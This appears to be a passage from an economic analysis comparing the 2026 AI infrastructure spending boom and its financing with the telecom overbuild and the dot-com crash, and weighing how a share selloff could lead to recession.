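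Capacity also grew much faster than the length of cable, because new equipment could send more channels of light down each fiber and more data down each channel. The best systems went from 40 channels in 1998 to nearly 160 by the end of 2000, according to the business-school case study *Level (3) Communications*, and the speed of each channel rose from 2.5 to 10 gigabits per second. Together, these changes let one fiber carry about 16 times as much data, so two years of equipment improvements could absorb four years of traffic growth without new cable.

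The new networks earned little until they attracted customers, so their builders borrowed. PBS's *Boom and Bust: The Telecommunications Industry* put the industry's outstanding loans at about $500 billion, or 5% of US GDP.

Some of the money came from the companies that made the equipment, a practice called vendor financing. By late 2000 Lucent, the largest US maker of telephone equipment, had committed about $8.1 billion to it, Nortel about $3.1 billion and Cisco about $2.4 billion. The supplier could report a sale immediately, but if the customer failed, the supplier lost both the customer and the loan. Eric Gonzales, a venture capitalist, told CNN Money (2001) that suppliers had let start-ups lease equipment without credit checks. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent more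 than $700 million.

By June 2001 about 95% of fiber was idle, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported that the bank Merrill Lynch estimated less than 9% was in use worldwide. Some people in the industry thought such figures were misleading. Digging up streets is expensive, so it makes sense to lay spare fiber for later, and Nancee Ruzicka of the research firm Yankee Group argued that the lines in operation were short of capacity. The network company Qwest pointed out that "lighting" a fiber, or installing the equipment that sends data through it, costs one to two times as much as laying it (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). Idle fiber therefore adds to competition only if somebody pays to light it. The fiber maker OFS Fitel rejected an estimate that traffic filled only 3% of active capacity, according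 to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*.

The share of idle fiber exaggerates the glut, as Qwest and OFS Fitel argued, though both had an interest in playing it down. Prices are better evidence, and Deseret News reported that the price of network capacity could fall 60% in 2001. If a company's price falls 60% while its traffic doubles, its revenue drops by a fifth, but it still owes the same amount on its loans.

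Once new funding became scarce, telecom companies cut their orders. Spending on telecom equipment had grown 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). The drop only returned spending to between its 1998 and 1999 levels, but it badly hurt suppliers that had prepared for more growth. JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in a year, mostly by writing down the value of companies it had bought during the boom. Corning, the largest fiber maker, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers.

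The internet access companies PSINet and Rhythms went bankrupt in 2001, and the network builder Global Crossing followed in January 2002. WorldCom went bankrupt that July with $107 billion of assets, the largest US bankruptcy up to then. It had hidden billions of dollars of costs, so overbuilding was not the only cause of its collapse.

### AI spending and cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend up to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, or about 2.3% of US GDP. US telecom companies spent about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of GDP. The comparison is loose because some of the four companies' spending is abroad or unrelated to AI, and because the $740 billion excludes other companies that build data centers.

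| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | Negative |

The spending forecasts come from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX is in the table because it now includes the AI developer xAI. Meta's cash-flow figure comes from *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026).

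Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled in a year, to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company expected to spend about $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The third-quarter spending exceeded the cash its business generated by 21%, or $9.1 billion. In the same quarter, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). These sales raised more than four times the shortfall, so most of the money was probably for later spending. Alphabet's plan for 2026 required another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter.

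Alphabet could still have brought its free cash flow back to zero by spending 18% less, because its business generated about $42 billion of cash in the quarter. A telecom start-up with little revenue could stop spending entirely and still be unable to pay its lenders. The analyst Luke Lango told clients that Alphabet's problem was how to pay for its spending, not a lack of demand.

Meta was also far from running out of money. In *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, Phillips (2026) pointed out on 23 October that it held more than $82 billion in cash and securities it could easily sell, but he thought the AI boom still depended on investors' willingness to keep funding it. Within a week, Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026) reported that Meta planned to raise a record $97.5 billion. Microsoft, the only one of the five with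 positive free cash flow, was reportedly preparing its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years, for about $25 billion.

### Borrowing and commitments

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that this financing links more parts of the global financial system, making trouble in one more likely to spread to others. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth. Investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings since July, but the Bank found that the effects on other markets had been limited and the UK financial system had been resilient. It was more worried that several problems could occur at once, since energy prices and government borrowing costs were also rising.

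The Bank of England expected hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings. Estimates that cover more companies and types of debt are higher. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of $599 billion and a separate Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion.

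Future commitments are much larger than the bonds. By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion was for future leases, some 30 years long, and $1.9 trillion was for equipment, energy and other orders. Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

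The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as payments for content at Alphabet and Amazon, and leaves out debts and leases that had already begun. The Bank of England's figure of just over $4 trillion adds existing debt and guarantees. It also covers SpaceX, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The difference between the two totals therefore looks reasonable.

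That $4 trillion is not directly comparable with the telecom industry's $500 billion of loans, because borrowers had already spent the $500 billion, while much of the $4 trillion is for things that nobody has delivered yet. Companies that order chips also get an asset that may earn back what it cost. But the commitments limit how quickly a company can cut its spending, and the ability to cut quickly is the main advantage that Alphabet and Meta have over the telecom builders.

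Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana shows how a large obligation can stay off a company's balance sheet. Meta agreed to rent the site for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20 years, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis. The project's bondholders wanted protection for longer than four years, so Meta also promised to cover their losses if it left before the 20 years were up. It considers that unlikely, so it records no debt for the promise. Accounting rules also keep the lease itself, initially worth about $12.3 billion, off the balance sheet until the rent starts.

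Meta would be most likely to leave early if demand for AI computing had fallen. The building would then probably be worth less, and the bondholders' losses would be larger, so Meta would have to pay when its own AI business was doing badly. In June, Meta's leases that had not yet begun, including Hyperion, totaled $347 billion.

Oracle and CoreWeave are more like the telecom builders. Oracle owed more than $100 billion by the end of 2025 and was the first large technology company whose AI spending made its free cash flow negative. According to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), Oracle said in October 2026 that it expected positive free cash flow again by 2028 and would ask suppliers for financing and customers for advance payment. CoreWeave owed about $21 billion at the end of 2025 and planned to spend $30–35 billion in 2026, about six times its 2025 revenue. Such companies need lenders to keep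 lending, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) notes that the extra interest lenders charge lower-rated AI borrowers had risen.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Suppose a chipmaker sells $40 billion of chips a year to customers who pay with their own money. It then invests $10 billion in an AI developer in return for shares, and the developer spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's reported sales rise 25%, to $50 billion.

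If the extra chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker also reports $6 billion more profit. The investment does not count as a cost, because the chipmaker now owns shares that it values at $10 billion. But it has $4 billion less cash than before, because it paid out $10 billion, received the same $10 billion back and spent $4 billion making the chips.

When the investment stops, sales drop back to $40 billion, a 20% fall even though no other customer has bought less. If shareholders valued the company at 25 times its profit, losing the extra $6 billion of profit could take $150 billion off its market value (ignoring tax). If the developer also fails, the chipmaker must write off its $10 billion of shares in the developer.

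The sale is still real. If the developer uses the chips to sell a popular service, it can pay for the next batch from its own revenue, and the shares may be a very good investment. The arrangement becomes a problem only if too few customers outside these companies pay for the services that run on the chips.

Nvidia has made several such investments. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, and it had earlier promised up to $10 billion to Anthropic. Both developers use many Nvidia chips, often through cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet.

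| Supplier | Promised to customers | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | $8.1 billion | 24% |
| Cisco, 2000 | $2.4 billion | 13% |
| Nortel, 2000 | $3.1 billion | 10% |
| Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic only | up to $40 billion | 19% |

Nvidia's two promises were about five times Lucent's total in dollars but smaller relative to sales. They came to about a third of Nvidia's profit for the year to January 2026, while Lucent had promised several times its annual profit. Nvidia took shares, which customers don't have to repay, so its investments can't push a customer into default as Lucent's loans could. But if a customer fails, its lenders are paid before its shareholders, so Nvidia could lose everything it put in.

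Like Nvidia, cloud companies take part in AI's circular financing by investing in their own customers. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which buys computing from it. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and sells it cloud services and AI chips. The supplier's profits then depend on its customer's value as well as that customer's orders. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments, which reduced its earnings per share by 55 cents. Lango attributed the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX, while the Korean news report *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) attributed it to both SpaceX and Anthropic.

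### Demand for AI computing

Customers were still buying more AI computing in autumn 2026, whereas telecom companies in 2001 had no comparable demand. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating margin was 36%. The Korean report attributes the growth to companies' demand for AI infrastructure and sales of Alphabet's own AI chips. Reuters reported that growth at Amazon's cloud business was speeding up and that Microsoft forecast strong growth at its own. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also concludes from the three companies' results that demand for AI was strong.

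Cloud revenue is weaker evidence when the customer is an AI developer spending its investors' money. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in signed contracts for services it had not yet delivered. About 45% of that, or $280 billion, came from OpenAI. The following month, OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, or more than $100 billion a year.

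OpenAI's annualized revenue, which had stalled at about $50 billion by the end of November, would cover less than half of that. Two months without growth is a short period, and $50 billion is a lot of revenue for a four-year-old product. But OpenAI's suppliers are building for rapid growth. In the telecom crash, internet traffic kept doubling every year, and the companies building the networks still failed because they had planned for much more.

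Some of OpenAI's customers may have gone to competitors. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. If businesses were moving from one AI developer to another, total demand for chips and data centers could have kept growing while OpenAI's revenue stayed flat.

Meta does not have a large cloud business, so its AI spending has to pay off mainly through advertising. Its revenue rose 26% in the year to the third quarter, which is very fast for a company of its size, but its costs rose 68% and its operating profit fell 37%, according to Meta (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the investments were paying off. They may have helped to bring in the extra $13.4 billion of revenue, but costs grew by $20.9 billion over the same period.

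AI companies have also been short of computing capacity, whereas the telecom builders had more fiber than traffic. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. AMD's Lisa Su was still describing a shortage of computing in October 2026. Chips left idle for lack of electricity aren't a sign of weak demand, but they earn nothing and lose value as newer models come out. The power shortage could also hurt chipmakers, because customers with nowhere to put more chips have little reason to order them.

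A shortage does not guarantee that demand will last. Network equipment was scarce for much of 2000, so some of Cisco's customers ordered more than they needed, to make sure they got enough. When supply caught up, they dropped the extra orders, leaving Cisco with the unsold stock that it wrote off in 2001. AI companies that commit to buying chips years in advance may also be ordering more than they need, though their contracts are harder to cancel.

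### How long chips and fiber last

Fiber in the ground lasts for decades. The original investors lost their money, but buyers got bankrupt companies' networks for a small fraction of their cost and could start using the spare fiber years later, when online video became popular.

AI chips age much faster than fiber-optic cable. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period to five years for some of its servers, partly because AI was developing so quickly. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US housing before the 2008 crisis, has argued that two to three years would be more realistic. A company that spends $100 billion on chips deducts about $17 billion a year from its reported profits if it expects the chips to last six years, and about $33 billion if it expects three. But companies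 still make money renting out five- and six-year-old chips for less demanding work.

If the four largest spenders put three fifths of their $740 billion into equipment that lasts six years and the rest into buildings that last 20, their 2026 spending alone will cost them about $90 billion a year in depreciation. Electricity, staff and interest are extra, and spending in 2027 will add more.

AI spending differs from telecom spending, but less than it may seem, because a fiber network also needs electronics. By Qwest's figures, the equipment that lights a fiber makes up half to two thirds of the cost of a working line, and that equipment soon became obsolete as better versions arrived. An AI data center also has long-lived parts, including the building and its power supply. The main difference is that telecom companies left most of their fiber unlit and so didn't have to buy electronics for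 it, while AI companies try to fill their buildings with chips as soon as they have power.

A surplus of AI chips would therefore probably not last as long as the surplus of fiber did. If companies stopped buying, most of today's chips would be out of date within about six years, and anyone who still wanted AI would have to order new ones. That would help chipmakers recover sooner than Corning, whose customers already had spare fiber. It would be worse for the chips' owners and anyone who had lent against them, because they couldn't wait ten years for demand to catch up.

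### New shares and lock-ups

Selling shares is safer for a company than borrowing because it never has to repay the money. But investors must find more money to buy the new shares, or sell other shares to pay for them.

About 860 companies held IPOs in the United States in 1999 and 2000, raising about $65 billion each year. Anthropic raised more than that in its November 2026 IPO, $81 billion, but the market had grown. Its IPO came to about 0.1% of the value of all US shares, compared with nearly 0.5% for the IPOs of 2000. Established companies were raising even more. Alphabet said in June that it had sold $84.8 billion of shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Meta planned to raise $97.5 billion, which Reuters linked to worries that existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. Together with Anthropic's IPO, these sales would come to about 0.3% of the market,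 not counting SpaceX, which also listed in 2026.

Founders, employees and early investors hold most of a newly listed company's shares, and they usually agree not to sell them for about 180 days, a period called a lock-up. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued in *DotCom Mania* (2003) that the end of these lock-ups helped burst the internet bubble. While few shares were available, optimists set the price, as they did with Palm. When lock-ups ended, insiders who thought the shares were too expensive could sell. In the long run after their lock-ups ended, internet shares did up to 33% worse, on average, than comparable investments, and more lock-ups than ever before ended around the time the market began to fall.

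The timing fits, but the cause is uncertain. Investors knew when each lock-up would end, so they should have allowed for it beforehand. Many companies had listed in late 1999 because prices were high, so many lock-ups would have ended around the spring of 2000 whatever started the crash. The theory also does little to explain the falls at Cisco and Microsoft, whose shares had traded freely for years.

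The same effect could still matter for Anthropic. It sold about 980 million of its roughly 17 billion shares, or less than 6%, in its IPO at $83 each. The remaining shares were worth about $1.33 trillion at that price. Alphabet and Amazon, which also do business with Anthropic, own some of them and may have reasons to keep them. If the others have a standard 180-day lock-up, their owners can start selling around 18 May 2027. The 2026 selloff therefore began before most of Anthropic's shares could be sold, while the dot-com crash began as many lock-ups were ending.

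## How did falling shares lead to the 2001 recession, and could it recur?

Falling share prices helped cause the 2001 recession mainly by leading companies to cut their investment. Households also lost wealth, but their spending kept growing, though more slowly. This could happen again, and Americans had more money in shares in 2026 than in 2000. In early December 2026, however, the economy was still growing, and few forecasters expected a recession in 2027.

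### Mackintosh's claim about the recession

In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (2026), Mackintosh wrote that the "big difference, so far" was that the dot-com bust led to a recession. The recession weakened sectors that the bust had spared and set off another deep selloff in 2001.

The recession lasted from March to November 2001, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates US recessions. It began almost a year after share prices peaked. There was no recession in 2000 either, so the lack of one does not distinguish 2026 from the first phase of the dot-com crash, which is the part Mackintosh compared it with.

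His account of the second selloff is only partly right. Measured by month-end prices, about 38% of the S&P 500's total loss in the dot-com crash came before March 2001, 13% during the recession from March to November, and 48% after it ended. Investors may have seen the recession coming, which would explain some of the early losses. His account best fits March to September 2001, when the index fell 22%, though the last part of that fall came after the attacks of 11 September.

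### How severe the recession was

Measured by output, the 2001 recession was one of the mildest on record in the US. GDP grew about 1% over the year as a whole and never fell more than about half a percent below its earlier high. But business investment, adjusted for inflation, fell about 2% in 2001 and 7% in 2002, after growing about 9% in 2000. Companies also ran down their inventories, which took nearly a percentage point off growth in 2001.

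Employers cut about 1.6 million jobs during the recession and roughly another million before hiring picked up in late 2003. Unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in June 2003. Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, points out in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* that unemployment did not return to its 2000 low until 2018 (Pringle, 2026).

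### Other causes of the recession

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. Oil prices roughly tripled between early 1999 and autumn 2000. Many companies had also replaced their computers before 2000 to avoid date errors when the year changed, so they needed fewer new ones afterwards.

Factory employment was already falling in the second half of 2000. The S&P 500 was still close to its record in September, so higher interest rates and oil prices were probably hurting the economy independently of the fall in shares.

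Housing is the best evidence that interest rates were not the main cause of the recession. Higher rates usually hit home building early, because most buyers borrow, yet home building grew slightly in 2001 while business investment fell. This evidence isn't conclusive, because mortgage rates had been falling since the middle of 2000. Higher rates can also push down both share prices and investment, so the Fed may have caused some of the apparent effect of the crash.

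### Companies cut investment

Falling shares can damage the economy through investment, household spending and credit. Mackintosh warned of all three in 2026, according to Kommersant.

A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares. A company worth $1 billion can raise $100 million by giving new investors about 9% of itself. If its value halves, it must give them about 17% to raise the same amount. Managers may also read the fall as a sign that customers will buy less, and cancel orders. Their suppliers then lose sales and start cutting back too.

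Investment kept rising until late 2000, several months after share prices peaked, and then fell for about two years. The cuts were deepest in industries that had overbuilt, such as telecom. Falling share prices were not the only cause, because a company with too much equipment stops buying more whatever its share price.

US business investment grew rapidly in 2026. In the third quarter, the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Business investment grew at a rate of 16.1% and equipment spending at 21.8% (牛, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, 2026). An earlier estimate for the quarter put growth in spending on computers and related equipment at 37.4% (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026).

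Business investment is about a seventh of GDP, so its 16.1% growth contributed more than two of the 4.3 percentage points of GDP growth. But much of the equipment was imported. If a US company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP. Trade took 3.2 points off growth in the third quarter, partly because of imported AI hardware.

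Imports would also limit the damage to the US economy if AI spending fell. Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics estimated that higher AI investment had added 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025, and that a 10% cut would take about 0.1% off GDP (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She expected the largest data-center companies to spend $800 billion in 2026, so a 10% cut would be $80 billion, or about 0.25% of GDP. Her estimate therefore implies that less than half of the lost spending would have gone to US production. She expected heavier losses in Asia, where even a slowdown in AI spending would take about three percentage points off Taiwan's growth in 2027 and one point off South Korea's.

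Redwood's figure for the United States is probably too low for a sudden bust. A 10% cut is less than half the 24% fall in telecom equipment spending in 2001, and the estimate seems to leave out the further drop in spending by laid-off workers and suppliers.

AI spending also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If it goes from $400 billion to $800 billion and stays there, it adds nothing to growth the following year. The largest data-center companies planned to raise their yearly spending by $500 billion from its 2026 level, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). If they held it steady instead, the economy would lose a boost that forecasters were counting on.

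JPMorgan's economists compared the US economy to a plane flying on one engine, where any worry about the engine is magnified, according to ifeng's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%* (2026). They still expected only a harmless slowdown in AI spending in 2027. The one-engine comparison goes too far, because consumer spending grew at a 4.2% rate in the third quarter and contributed nearly three percentage points to growth. But some of that spending also depended on share prices.

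### Households spend less

People who lose wealth tend to spend less. The size of this wealth effect is hard to measure, because share prices also fall when investors expect a recession. Households may then cut back because they fear for their jobs, whether or not they own shares.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, addressed this problem by comparing US counties. When the whole market rises, people in a county with many shareholders gain more than people elsewhere. If they spend some of the gain, local restaurants and shops should hire more staff, while factories that sell to the whole country should not. The researchers found this pattern. They then used an economic model to infer household spending from the growth in local pay, and estimated that two years after a gain, each extra dollar of share wealth raises annual spending by about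 3.2 cents.

Other estimates vary widely. Studies of national data found between very little and about 6 cents. One study of US households found 5 to 15 cents, but an update with more data found weaker effects. Two studies that compared US states found almost nothing. A study of detailed Swedish records found about 3 cents among people who own most of the shares. Three cents is a reasonable middle figure, but the true effect could easily be half or twice as large.

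If US households cut annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $5 trillion loss would reduce spending by about $150 billion a year. Americans were spending roughly $22 trillion a year in late 2026, so this is about 0.7% of consumption, or nearly 0.5% of GDP. Consumption usually grows by 2% to 3% a year after inflation, so a loss of this size would slow that growth but not stop it.

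The 2026 selloff was roughly this large. US households owned about $51 trillion of shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, according to Econbrowser's *What If?*. If those holdings grew as fast as the S&P 500, they were worth about $64 trillion at the October 2026 record, and a fall of about 8% would have erased $5 trillion. The index was 11.6% below that record on 20 November and 6.7% below it on 4 December. Households probably lost a little less than these falls imply, since some mutual funds hold bonds.

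A $5 trillion loss was much larger relative to spending in 2001, when Americans spent about $7 trillion a year. By the same calculation, it would have cut consumption by about 2%. Yet consumption grew about 2.5% in both 2001 and 2002, helped by lower interest rates, tax rebates and rising house prices. This growth is consistent with Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' results, because they assume in their estimates for the whole economy that the central bank does nothing to offset the change in wealth.

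"Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy" estimates that a 20% rise in share prices would raise total hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years. If falls work the same way, the 11.6% drop by 20 November would have reduced hours by about 0.4%, equivalent to more than 600,000 jobs, if it had lasted and the Fed had not responded.

Households were more exposed to share prices in 2026 than in 2000. Shares made up 21% of their wealth, about a quarter more than at the height of the dot-com boom, according to The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*. Relative to GDP, the value of their shares was about 50% higher than in 2000, according to The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks*. Both estimates predate the selloff, which narrowed the gap with 2000 but did not close it.

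Estimates of how much rising shares had supported spending also differ. Redwood put the boost from the past year's rally at about 0.4% of GDP and expected a selloff to cause a drag of similar size. In Econbrowser's *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?*, Banque de France economists attributed about half of the growth in US consumption in 2025 to share gains, which would be around twice Redwood's figure.

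Falling share prices do not always reduce spending. The Economist gives the example of 2022, when they fell by about a quarter but consumption kept growing. Many households still had savings from the pandemic, and jobs were plentiful. The saving rate in October 2026 was only 4.1%, so households had less of a cushion.

Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October 2026, as Brown reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), but the selloff is unlikely to be the reason. The S&P 500 was only about 3% below its record at the end of that month, and the wealth effect takes a year or two to build up.

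### Gopinath's estimate

Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the dot-com scale would cost US households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of the country's 2024 GDP. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion, about 20% of GDP in the rest of the world, she wrote in an article that Ara's *What if the AI bubble bursts* reprints.

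She assumed a market fall of 50% to 60% over two years, according to Spoken Goods' *The Indicator from Planet Money* (2025), a summary of a podcast about her work. On those assumptions, consumption growth would drop by 3.5 percentage points and US economic growth by about two, enough to halt economic growth.

Her spending figure is consistent with the county research. A 3.5% drop in consumption equaled a little over $700 billion at the time, or about 3.6 cents for each dollar of wealth lost. Her estimate of the wealth loss is, if anything, low. A 50% to 60% fall in $51 trillion of shares and funds would erase at least $25 trillion, so she must have counted fewer holdings or assumed that households' investments would fall less than the market.

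In *What If?*, the economist Menzie Chinn used a milder assumption, that shares would fall by 26%, as they did over the period he chose from the dot-com bust. Applying that fall to households' shareholdings in 2025 gives a loss of about $13 trillion.

| Loss to US households | Spending cut at 2 cents | At 3.2 cents | At 6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion (2026 selloff, roughly) | $100 billion (0.5%) | $160 billion (0.7%) | $300 billion (1.4%) |
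| $13 trillion (Chinn) | $260 billion (1.2%) | $416 billion (1.9%) | $780 billion (3.5%) |
| $20 trillion (Gopinath) | $400 billion (1.8%) | $640 billion (2.9%) | $1,200 billion (5.5%) |

The percentages are shares of yearly US consumption in late 2026. A $5 trillion loss would probably not cause a recession by itself on any of these estimates, but a $20 trillion loss plausibly could. In *AI briefing*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, used the 2-cent figure to calculate that a $10 trillion loss would reduce spending by about 0.65% of GDP.

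In February 2026, Gopinath added that the rest of the world would lose twice as much relative to GDP as it did in the dot-com crash, according to Finviz's *Gita Gopinath warns of 15 trillion global loss*. The S&P 500 then rose to a record about 17% above its level when her article appeared. The same percentage fall from that record would have cost US households about $23 trillion.

### Lenders tighten credit

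When shares fall and borrowers start to fail, lenders charge more and lend less, even to healthy companies. In early 2001, about 60% of banks in a Federal Reserve survey said they had made it harder for large companies to borrow. Losses on telecom loans and bonds were heavy but did not bring down the banking system, and only four insured US banks failed that year. This is one reason the recession was much milder than the one that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

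By 2026 much of the lending to AI companies came from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies and often also borrow from banks. Suppose a data center costs $100 million, and a fund lends $70 million of that, including $40 million it borrowed from a bank. If the data center later sells for only $50 million, the owner loses its whole $30 million. The fund repays the bank and has $10 million left of its own $30 million. The bank loses nothing, but the fund can now lend far less.

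The Bank for International Settlements estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI companies. US banks had in turn lent well over $1 trillion to funds and other financial companies. Only part of that money financed AI projects, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how much banks stood to lose if the projects failed.

Economists disagree about how dangerous this lending is. Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to President Biden, said in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026) that borrowing was an added worry, because companies had paid for the early boom mostly with their own cash. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University argues in *After the AI Crash* (2026) that opaque financing could make a bust resemble 2008 more than 2001. Bivens thinks the AI boom's financing is less fragile than that of the housing bubble. He adds that about half of the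 wealth lost in 2008 was in housing, where each lost dollar reduces spending at least twice as much as a dollar lost in shares.

Bivens has the stronger case on the size of the danger, because the largest AI borrowers are still very profitable, whereas the borrowers before 2008 included millions of households with loans against their homes. But Ramzanali's point about opacity is hard to dismiss, since few people in early 2007 knew which banks held the worst mortgage debt.

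### Interest rates

On 3 January 2001 the Fed unexpectedly cut its main rate by half a percentage point, and the Nasdaq Composite rose 14% that day. The Fed cut the rate 11 times that year, from 6.5% to 1.75%. The first cuts came too late to prevent a recession that began in March, but the cuts made homes and cars cheaper to finance and probably kept the recession mild.

By contrast, the Fed raised rates in September 2026. In early December, traders saw a roughly 95% chance that it would raise them again, by a quarter point, at its meeting on 8–9 December, according to Xinhua. They also expected two more increases in 2027, down from three before the November jobs report. Reuters attributed the expected December increase to fast growth and rising inflation.

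| | May 2000 | January 2001 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the S&P 500's high | 2 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| Fed's main rate | Raised | Cut | Increase expected |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | about 6.4% | about 5.2% | about 5.0% |
| Core inflation | under 2% | about 2% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The Fed's position in 2026 was less unusual than it looks when compared with January 2001. Two months after the S&P 500 peaked in 2000, the Fed was also raising rates, by half a point. It started cutting only after the economy had visibly weakened, and it could do the same again.

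Inflation could make that harder. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, was 3.3% in October 2026, well above the Fed's 2% target, so cutting rates early would be riskier than it was in 2001. But rates in 2026 were high enough to leave plenty of room for cuts.

The government also had less room to help in 2026 than in 2001. It was running a budget surplus in 2000 and sent taxpayers rebates in 2001. By late 2025, federal debt was about 120% of GDP, roughly twice its level in 2000. Pearce expects the next recession to be deeper and more painful, partly because of this limited room and because a housing boom supported the economy after 2001. But housing was already weak in 2026, with mortgage rates near 7%, so it had less far to fall, and lower rates might revive it.

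### The jobs report for November 2026

The U.S. economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of roughly 90,000. The government also cut its estimates of job gains from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October, as Brown reported in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, its lowest since January 2025.

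The two figures come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households. The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 41 of every 1,000 people in the labor force are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate falls from 4.1% to 4.0% even though nobody has found a job. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

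Lower immigration is one reason the labor force is shrinking. With fewer new workers, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low, so weak job growth is no longer clear evidence of a weak economy.

Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that employers could not find the workers they wanted. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak". Hourly wages rose only 3% over the year, the slowest growth in more than five years and less than inflation of 3.7%. This supports Long's reading, because employers usually have to pay more when workers are scarce.

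One month of data is not enough to support either reading. The employer survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so the true figure could have been a healthy gain. Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month from September to November, which is slow but not typical of a recession. Manufacturing and construction, which benefit from data-center building, added a combined 21,000 jobs in November. Those jobs would be among the first lost if AI investment fell.

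### Recession forecasts

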